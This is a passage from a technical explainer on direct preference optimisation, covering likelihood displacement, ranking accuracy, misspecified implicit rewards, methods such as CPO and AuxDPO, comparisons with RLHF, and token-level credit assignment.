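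Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this pattern in real models and named it likelihood displacement. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred one-token answers to questions about whether the model agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

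| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of yes |

The bottom row has one of the largest falls, but the fall does no harm because the model still answers yes. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses, which often happened in these tests when the two answers in the pair were similar in meaning.

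In earlier explanations, displacement (the fall in the preferred response's probability) was due to limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of examples, or the fine-tuning before DPO. In these experiments, training on one prompt with one-token responses was enough to cause it. It also occurred in models that skipped the fine-tuning, and with IPO, which, like DPO, constrains only the gap between the two responses.

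### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues analysed how the preferred response's probability changes during training, under the simplifying assumptions that the steps are infinitely small and that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely. The analysis led them to a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H(y) is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of response y, the score is

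H(y_w)·H(y_l) − ‖H(y_w)‖².

A high score means this model represents the two responses similarly, and it predicts a larger drop in the preferred response's probability. The formula sets coefficients that actually vary to 1, so it's an approximation that needs testing.

They tested it by sorting preference datasets by CHES score and running DPO on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, sets with higher scores always lost more log-probability on the preferred responses, for all three models. In the lowest-scoring sets, the preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, so the raw score partly measures length.

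Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and both models ended up refusing less often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, the researchers sampled two responses from each model and labelled refusals as better than compliance, using a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only goal of this training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

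Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

Discarding 85% or more of the data is a serious drawback, and this case was unusually suited to filtering. The pairs with high scores tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers, and a developer could have found those from the judge's labels alone. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

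### Displacement in ordinary training

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. It's less clear how often this makes the model worse. It probably does in mathematics, where few responses to a problem are correct, so probability taken from a correct answer will usually go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers which found that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. Those results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since DPO could damage reasoning in other ways.

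Recent papers disagree about the best fix. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected response by an amount that depends on the pair's current probabilities. It also describes an older method, DPO-Positive, that stops the preferred response's likelihood from falling. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty that conserves the pair's total probability. In the opening example, that total fell from 30% to 11%, so this penalty would act directly on the loss of probability to other responses. The same paper traces displacement to a few outlier tokens, which suggests that part of the process can't be seen from whole-response probabilities.

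*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs, including those that cause displacement, instead of filtering them out, and for introducing the data in order of difficulty. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, its method, MixDPO, did better than both DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term. This is evidence against discarding such pairs when the aim is general quality, but it doesn't contradict the refusal experiment, where displacement undid the behaviour that training was meant to strengthen.

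### When the reference policy favours the rejected response

In the cases so far, the preferred response lost probability during training. It can also start out less likely than the rejected one and stay that way, even if DPO shifts the odds towards the preferred response.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This is stricter than Wills and colleagues' contextual preference accuracy, which counts any improvement over the reference. Chen and colleagues tested four open models: Zephyr and Tülu 2, both trained with DPO, plus Llama 2 Chat and Gemma. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, a set of model responses with preference labels, the four models ranked only 40% to 42%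 of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length.

They compared this with what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of annotators prefers the better response, the best policy under either DPO or RLHF has

odds of better to worse = reference odds × (α/(1−α))^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, even an 80% preference is enough to correct most mistaken rankings. Without the length adjustment, the median accuracy of the ideal policies over a range of β was between 93% and 99%, depending on the model. These figures are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues treated unanimous votes as near-certain preferences, but that cannot fully explain a gap of more than 50 points.

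Training mostly stopped long before this optimum. When the team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with DPO on Anthropic's conversations, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. It mainly widened the margins of pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues proved that the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it is at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.47 if c = 5, to 0.13 if c = 20, and to 0.007 if c = 50. Values of c this large are common for pairs of long texts. By the time the policy makes the two responses equally likely in the c = 50 case, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient has also fallen to 0.007, so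 the pair has almost no further effect on training.

A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers. A longer response usually has a lower probability because it has more tokens, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a test of quality. In their Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The models they surveyed are now old, but the formulas still apply to any model trained with DPO.

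### Does a bad reference break the equivalence with RLHF?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a stronger claim. Their theorem, published at ICML 2026, says that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if, for every labelled pair,

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

In other words, the reward gap must be large enough to overcome any preference the reference policy has for the worse response. When it isn't, they argue, RLHF converges to its own optimum, but DPO optimises for a relative advantage over the reference and can get stuck in an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference but still favour the rejected response.

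We can test the theorem with two responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. The condition fails because log(0.1/0.9) is about −2.2, which is below −1. The RLHF optimum multiplies the better response's odds by e, from 0.11 to 0.30, which raises its probability to 0.23. The worse response is therefore still more than three times as likely as the better one under the RLHF optimum.

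Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. With labels in that proportion, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which again multiplies the odds by e and gives the better response a probability of 0.23. The two methods reach the same policy even though the theorem's condition fails. DPO's derivation substitutes the difference in implicit rewards for the difference in rewards, and the two are equal whichever response the policy favours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the condition concerns the objectives and not this substitution.

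To prove that the objectives differ, they start from the RLHF optimum, shift a little probability towards the preferred response, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels that favour that response. In the example, raising the margin from 1 to 1.2 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.31 to 0.26. Once we include the 27% of labels that favour the other response, the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.586. The step also doesn't depend on the assumption that the reference is bad, so it would apply equally to a good one.

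The theorem therefore fails whichever kind of labels we assume. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry frequencies, DPO and RLHF agree even with a bad reference. If every label favours the same response, DPO's margin grows without limit even with a good reference, so the methods differ although the condition holds. What separates them here is the one-sided labels, not the reference policy. (A restricted policy class can also reverse preferences, but the example allows any policy.)

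The argument does show that the DPO loss can fall without the policy coming to favour the better response. The KL penalty makes this possible, and RLHF has the same penalty. Yang and colleagues object that DPO's loss curve doesn't reveal the problem. That's true, but a developer can detect it by recording both responses' probabilities during training, which would also reveal likelihood displacement.

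They found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, so the average gap was 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of that size would mean that annotators preferred the better response 50.5% of the time. If they preferred it 80% of the time, the gap divided by β would be 13.9. The reference policy's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7, so if they were roughly normally distributed, about a third of pairs would still violate the condition. At either reward scale, the reference policy often strongly favours the worse response.

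### Forcing the preferred response ahead

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a reward for making the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. In the loss, this subtracts an extra amount from DPO's margin:

γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)),

where γ sets the strength. In the two-response example, γ must exceed about 0.11 for the better response to pass 50%. This deliberately changes RLHF's objective and doesn't restore equivalence with the original one. With a large enough γ, their theorem promises that the best policy will favour the preferred response in every labelled pair. That can't hold if two annotators disagree about the same pair, and it isn't desirable where a label is wrong.

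The formula also can't apply literally to long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the extra term would be extremely large. The experiments used γ = 0.25, so they presumably used rescaled probabilities.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with responses to UltraFeedback prompts, CPO's advantage with an ordinary reference was modest. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, it scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals only just failed to overlap. The advantage was much larger when the team deliberately spoiled the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset:

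| Share of data used to spoil the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These are also length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, but with a newer judge, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figures. They are good evidence that an extra margin helps when the reference is bad, whether or not the theorem is right. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls "premature satisfaction": when the reference favours the rejected response, DPO's training signal for the pair weakens too soon. A simpler fix, treating the reference as neutral wherever it favours the rejected response, did worse in Yang and colleagues' test, with a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9% against CPO's 34.0%. All of these comparisons used a single 8-billion-parameter model,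 and Yang and colleagues say the method still needs testing on larger ones.

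## Which rewards can a real language model's implicit reward express?

A language model's implicit reward can express only the rewards that some setting of the model's weights produces. If the reward behind people's preferences isn't among them, DPO finds the closest reward that is, and which reward counts as closest depends on how often annotators compared each pair of responses. The trained policy can then rank a worse response above the best one, or earn less reward than the model it started from. This can happen even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

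The equivalence theorem assumes that the policy can take any form. But a model with 8 billion weights can vary in at most 8 billion independent directions, far fewer than there are possible responses to a single prompt. The policies it can reach therefore form a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all policies, and its implicit rewards are limited in the same way within the space of all rewards.

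### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out where on that surface DPO ends up. Let p(y,y′) be the true probability that annotators prefer y to y′, let p_θ(y,y′) be the probability implied by the policy with weights θ, and let n(y,y′) be the number of times annotators compared the two. With enough labels for the observed frequencies to match the true ones, DPO minimises

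Σ n(y,y′) KL(p(y,y′) ‖ p_θ(y,y′)),

where the sum runs over all prompts and pairs. The proof is short, because the average DPO loss on a pair equals this divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy.

Geometrically, this projects the true reward onto the surface. If the true reward already lies on the surface, the policy can match every pair and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the policy must get some pairs wrong, and DPO makes larger errors on rarely compared pairs in order to fit the common ones. The counts had a similar effect on the lopsided preference cycle, but no score could fit that cycle, whereas here a correct score exists that the network can't express.

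### Three responses and one weight

In an example from the same paper, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely, and this starting policy is also the reference policy. Its implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, plus a shared constant.

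The third response is therefore always halfway between the other two, although it should rank last. If θ is positive, the policy correctly ranks the first response above the third, but puts the second at the bottom. If θ is negative, it correctly puts the second response at the top, but ranks the third above the first.

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Annotators choose the first 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward margin of 1, so DPO sets βθ to about 1. This also makes the first response's implicit reward 2 higher than the second's, when it should be 1 lower. At β = 10, θ is about 0.1, and the probabilities of the three responses change from a third each to 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The second response, which is the best, becomes the least likely, and the expected reward falls from 2.00 to about 1.97.

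The fall is small only because such a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. At β = 0.1, the same data give θ = 10, and the policy produces the first response more than 99.9% of the time. Its expected reward is 2.00, the same as at the start. RLHF with the true reward would make the policy produce the second response almost every time, for an expected reward of 3.00.

Here DPO shifts the odds towards the worse response, and none of the problems from the previous sections is the cause. The labels are plentiful and follow Bradley-Terry, the reference policy gives every response a probability of a third, and DPO minimises its loss exactly. Gopalan and colleagues point out that likelihood displacement is milder than this because, as usually described, it still shifts the odds towards the preferred response.

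They also ran the example with 50 comparisons of the first response with the third and 5 of every other pair, then with 10 of every pair. Their results match β = 1. The last row is the exact RLHF optimum for that β.

| Method | θ, uneven data | Expected reward | θ, even data | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.43 | 2.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 1.97 | −0.10 | 2.03 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 2.20 | −0.50 | 2.20 |
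| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 2.42 | −1.00 | 2.42 |

IPO makes the same mistake as DPO on the uneven data because it changes the loss but the policy still has only one weight. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as the remedy.

### Why RLHF can avoid the mistake

An explicit reward model that can set each response's score independently would recover the right reward gaps from the same comparisons. The uneven counts would make the estimates of some gaps less precise, but with enough labels this wouldn't matter. Reinforcement learning would then search for the θ that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty.

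The starting policy is one of the candidates, and its penalty is zero. The best candidate must score at least as well after its own penalty is subtracted, so its expected reward can't be lower than the starting policy's. This argument works for any policy class, but it requires an accurate reward model. A reward model that also had to place the third response halfway between the others would learn the same wrong scores as DPO.

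RLHF still requires a compromise in the example, because its policy also has only one weight. But RLHF sets that weight by how much reward the policy's responses receive, whereas DPO sets it by how well the policy predicts the labels. At β = 10, RLHF sets θ to about −0.05, which raises the expected reward to 2.02.

Gopalan and colleagues analyse this for large β, where the policy stays so close to the reference that the surface looks flat. RLHF then moves the weights from their starting values θ₀ to

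θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy's distribution changes when the weights change. If F has no inverse, a generalised inverse is used instead. This update is a natural policy gradient step, which is standard in reinforcement learning. In the example, g is −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ should be −0.5/β.

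This approximation is good at β = 10, where the exact value is −0.053 and the formula gives −0.05. At β = 1 it's off by a factor of two. The projection result holds at any β, but the local analysis of RLHF is less reliable at the values developers normally use, such as 0.1.

On the even data, DPO's θ of −0.43 was close to the formula's −0.50. This is because the sigmoid is nearly straight when reward gaps are small, so DPO becomes a least-squares fit to the differences in reward. If the two responses in each pair are also independent draws from the reference policy, that fit has the same solution as the local RLHF step. The small discrepancy here comes from gaps of 1 and 2, which are large enough for the sigmoid's curve to matter. So DPO's original recipe, which samples both responses from the SFT model, gives some protection against this failure, but reusing comparisons of other models'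 responses removes it.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, so that the offsets can represent the part of the reward that the policy can't. A dataset of n pairs needs 2n offsets. Training fits the offsets together with the policy's weights, but the finished policy doesn't use the offsets.

If the offsets could take any values, they could explain the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO prevents this with a constraint derived from the local RLHF formula, in which the reward appears only through g. Two rewards with the same g lead to the same RLHF policy, so adding a pattern of offsets whose g is zero doesn't change that policy. AuxDPO requires the offsets to stay within the set of such patterns, which is called a null space.

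In the example, g depends only on the difference between the first two rewards, so the first two offsets must be equal. The policy can express rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the offsets can add 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which gives the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. AuxDPO can therefore fit every pair exactly, so the counts no longer matter and θ settles at −0.5/β for both datasets in the table. AuxDPO falls short of the exact RLHF optimum at β = 1 because its constraint uses the large-β approximation.

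A large model has too many possible responses to check the constraint on all of them, so Gopalan and colleagues check it on each batch of training data and penalise violations. Because the model has billions of trainable weights and a batch has only a few responses, the gradients of those responses are almost certainly linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. Their code includes a small term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero, so the offsets in these runs satisfy the constraint only roughly, and the guarantee for the ideal version doesn't obviously apply to them.

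The results are still good. They trained all the weights of three models and tested the largest, Llama-3.1-8B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten options each. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly after training on either UltraFeedback or pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro itself.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
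|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

UltraFeedback contains general chat responses, so a gain of 14 points on exam questions probably comes more from a change in how the model answers than from new knowledge. A second test, on RewardBench 2, measured how often a model gave the better of two responses a higher probability. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 8% relative to its starting point, whereas training with AuxDPO raised it by 18%. However, IPO gained slightly more than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro with the 1-billion-parameter Llama (14.6% against 12.5%). AuxDPO also needs much more memory than DPO. In the 8-billion-parameter run, most of the GPUs used about 82 GiB each with AuxDPO and 29 GiB with DPO.

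### When the reward model is restricted too

The discussion so far has assumed that RLHF's reward model can express the true reward. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop this assumption and study cases where the reward model, the policy, or both are too restricted. They score RLHF and DPO by RLHF's objective, the expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and assume Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimisation.

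| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the best policy? | Which method does better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both are restricted in the same way, otherwise either can win |

When only the reward model is restricted, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't use one. Training on a distorted reward can steer a policy away from the best behaviour, even if the policy is capable of it. This could happen when developers pair a large policy with a small reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

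If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, the two methods learn the same reward. They also end with the same policy, since DPO's policy is already the best one for its implicit reward. When one method's class of rewards strictly contains the other's, either method can produce the better policy. The larger class always allows a better fit to the labels, but a reward that fits them better on average can still lead to a worse policy.

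Shi and colleagues also studied online DPO, which keeps sampling pairs from the current policy and having them labelled. The new pairs change the counts, and therefore the result of the projection. When the reward model and the policy are restricted in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO. When only the policy is restricted, in some cases online DPO can't match RLHF, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the RLHF objective more closely. Better data collection can therefore reduce the damage from a restricted policy class, but is not guaranteed to remove it.

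To test the predictions, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and used an existing harmlessness-scoring model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was restricted. It lost when only the reward model was restricted, and also when both were, which they attributed to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

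These results agree with the theory, but in the first comparison RLHF used the harmlessness model itself as its reward, so it didn't have to learn one from preferences. GPT-2-large is also very old and small. Shi and colleagues cite larger experiments by others in support, including the film-review test in the original DPO paper. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in that test to a weak reward model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward.

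### Why the policy has the harder job

It is hard to establish directly which row of the table applies to real models, but Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be restricted than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy generates one token at a time, so its probabilities for each token have to reflect how well the possible continuations are likely to turn out. For example, a reward model only has to recognise a correct proof to reward it, while a policy has to favour, from the first line, approaches that tend to lead to one.

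These token-level values also depend on the reference policy, because they average over the continuations it would generate. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. Shi and colleagues used this to derive a result about how many labels each method needs, even when neither model is restricted.

In this construction, the model outputs two tokens. The first token has d features, but only k of them affect its reward, with k much smaller than d. A reward model can exploit this sparsity with an estimator that favours weights of zero. DPO's policy must also reflect how the first token affects the reward expected from the second, and in this example that makes nearly all d features relevant. With n comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward differences is at most of order √(k log d/n) for the reward model, ignoring some logarithmic factors. For DPO, it's at least of order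 d/n.

The gap closes as the data grow, because DPO's bound falls as d/n while the reward model's falls only as 1/√n. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, and leaving out constants, 100,000 comparisons give errors of about 0.03 for the reward model and 0.10 for DPO. The two bounds cross at roughly a million comparisons, after which the theorem no longer shows an advantage for RLHF. The corresponding bounds on the quality of the final policy cross at about 48,000 comparisons, if one also ignores factors that depend on the data. The result also fixes the weights for the second token in advance and relies on the sparse estimator, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't use.

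### Counting dimensions

An earlier analysis gives simpler bounds. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. Suppose that both classes contain what they need. The loss of expected reward due to limited data is then of order

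√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Nika and colleagues compare both methods with the policy that would be best without a KL penalty, so part of each method's shortfall in reward comes from the penalty.

With 100,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, again ignoring constants, RLHF's bound is 0.03 and DPO's is 0.01 if both dimensions are 100, so DPO looks better. If the policy's dimension is 10,000 instead, DPO's bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing because rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. Tuning β lowers DPO's bound to √(d_P/n), or 0.32. The two bounds then depend on the amount of data in the same way, and RLHF has the advantage whenever the reward is simpler than the policy.

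These formulas are hard to apply to language models. A reward model is often a copy of the policy with a new last layer, so counting weights gives nearly the same dimension for both. So the argument that policies are harder to learn must depend on the complexity of the task, which nobody knows how to measure.

Nika and colleagues also considered true rewards that aren't linear. RLHF then has an extra error that more data can't reduce, whereas lowering β as the data grow can shrink DPO's extra error. This agrees with the third row of the table. But the DPO result assumes that the KL divergence between the closest policy in the class and the true optimum stays bounded as β falls. A lower β concentrates the optimum on fewer responses, so this divergence can grow as fast as 1/β, which would cancel the benefit.

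### Are very large networks restricted in practice?

The restriction might hardly matter for modern networks because they are so large. Yang and colleagues assume something similar in their analysis of CPO. They expect only a small gap between what the policy class can express and what their theorem needs, as long as the network has far more weights than it needs to fit the data, but they don't measure the gap.

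The reply is probably right about the labelled pairs. If the gradients of all the labelled responses are linearly independent, small changes to the weights can produce any small pattern of margins on those pairs. Fitting one pair then need not worsen the fit to another, and the counts no longer matter. The three-response example fails because its three pairs all depend on one weight, whereas a model trained on tens of thousands of pairs has billions of weights.

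The great majority of responses the model could write have no labels. Their probabilities depend on the same weights as those of the labelled responses, but the labels don't constrain them directly. Yang and colleagues' assumption doesn't constrain them either, because it defines the gap only over the labelled pairs. A network can therefore fit every label and still have the wrong implicit reward for other responses, which is partly a problem of generalising to unseen responses.

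According to a summary of Gopalan's 2025 talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, DPO is sound for infinitely expressive models but fails for real ones, which have finitely many parameters. That's too strong as a general rule. A finite model has no problem if its implicit reward can match the true reward exactly, and only a small one if it can come close. No one has measured how close a large language model can come, and doing so would require knowing the true reward.

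The best available evidence comes from varying how much of a model is trained. Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last quarter, half or three quarters of the layers, and in some runs only the last block or a small adapter inside it. Accuracy generally rose with the share of weights trained and levelled off above 75%. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when only the last block or the adapter was trained, as one would expect if restricting the trainable weights caused the gap. This matters in practice because many developers train adapters to save memory.

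But AuxDPO also did better when all 8 billion weights could change, and labelled pairs should compete only slightly in that case. The restriction may still matter through the unlabelled responses. The offsets might also help in a simpler way, by absorbing part of the margin on noisy pairs so that the policy doesn't have to fit them so closely. Training with offsets but without the null-space constraint would help separate the two explanations.

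## Can DPO assign credit to steps, turns and actions?

DPO can only partly assign credit to steps, turns and actions. Its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a trained model has a score for every token it writes. With enough comparisons, these scores would show whether each token made a good response more or less likely. But labels on whole responses constrain only the sum, and in real datasets the way it is divided among tokens depends largely on how the network generalises. In conversations and agent tasks, where users and tools also act, even the sum can be wrong, because DPO can't tell whether a good outcome came from the model's decisions or from luck.

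### Text as a sequence of choices

Earlier sections treated a whole response as one choice. Reinforcement learning can also treat it as a series of decisions. In this token-level decision process, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is s with that token added. Each token can have its own reward r(s,a), called a dense reward, whereas RLHF's reward model normally gives a single score at the end. The sum of the token rewards is the response's total reward, which replaces that score in the Bradley-Terry model.

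Two of DPO's inventors were among the team that derived the method again in this setting, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*. Their derivation uses the optimal value V*(s), which is the highest expected future reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve from state s. It is zero once the response has ended. For a single token, the optimal policy π* satisfies

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

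The log-ratio of a token therefore measures its own reward plus the change it makes to the reward expected from the rest of the response. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage. A token with no reward of its own can have a high advantage if it makes a good continuation more likely.

Now add up the log-ratios over the whole response. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting value remains:

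total reward = V*(s₀) + Σ β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

Two responses to the same prompt have the same starting value, V*(s₀), which cancels when annotators compare them. This value equals β log Z(x) in the original derivation. The resulting loss is the ordinary DPO loss, so training is unchanged, but the new derivation changes how we can interpret a trained model.

### What whole-response labels leave open

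Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's log-ratios can represent any dense reward, meaning that an optimal policy for the reward has log-ratios that predict the same preferences. The proof uses a result on reward shaping that they credit to Ng and colleagues (1999). For any function Φ of the state, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every token leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The log-ratio is the original reward shaped with V* as Φ.

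So DPO can represent the optimal policy for any token rewards, but it can't recover the rewards themselves. Suppose a response has two tokens, where the first is A or B and the second is C or D. The total reward is 2 for AC and 0 for anything else, as in a problem where both steps have to be right. The reference policy chooses each token with probability 1/2, and β = 1. The table shows three ways of dividing the reward between the tokens, with the optimal policy's log-ratios in the last column.

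| Token | All at the end | Split | All at the start | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.48 |
| C after A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| D after A | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1.43 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| C or D after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same in all three cases, so no number of labels on whole responses could distinguish them. This doesn't harm the policy, because the same policy is best for all three. The log-ratios also assign credit sensibly. They penalise B and the D that follows A, either of which ruins the response, and assign nothing to the token after B, when the response can no longer succeed. At β = 0.1 the pattern is clearer, with about −1.9 for each of the two mistakes and 0.07 for each correct token.

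However, DPO arrives at these log-ratios only if the comparisons cover all four responses. Suppose annotators compare only AC with BD and prefer AC 88% of the time. A policy could fit this by writing A 88% of the time and choosing the second token at random. It could also choose the first token at random, then write C 88% of the time whichever token came first. Either way, AC has probability 44% and BD 6%, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the policy that credits the first token writes AD 44% of the time, while the one that credits the second token writes it 6% of the time.

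Comparing AC with AD would help because both responses start with A, so A's log-ratio cancels and the whole margin must come from the second token. Step-level variants of DPO use this by comparing different next steps after the same partial solution. However, a person or an automated method has to judge those steps, so a gain over ordinary DPO may come from the extra supervision.

### Do the log-ratios pick out the right tokens?

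Rafailov and colleagues checked this by eye. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on the Reddit summaries, then put two mistakes into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, the mistakes stood out and the colours of the other tokens hardly changed. They call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies. A false salary is also an easy case, because the mistake is confined to a few tokens.

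They also tested the idea with beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. If a DPO model's probabilities reflect future reward, searching for probable text should find text with high reward. On 256 held-out posts, keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimisation of the learned reward. This support is indirect, since beam search can also help models without preference training.

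The average log-ratio over tokens that the reference policy would write is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever training has changed the policy. In the two-token example, the average for the first token is −0.24. A token with a slightly negative log-ratio may therefore be better than average. Rafailov and colleagues use this negative average to explain why preferred responses tend to lose probability when developers have first fine-tuned the reference policy on them.

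### Giving tokens different weights

DPO adds up the tokens' log-ratios with equal weights. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, weight them using the results of an earlier run. They first train a model with DPO and record its log-ratio r̂ for every token in the dataset. In a second run, they multiply each token's contribution by 1 + αr̂ in preferred responses and by 1 − αr̂ in dispreferred ones, where α is a small positive constant. The largest weights therefore go to the tokens whose probability the first run raised most in preferred responses and lowered most in dispreferred ones.

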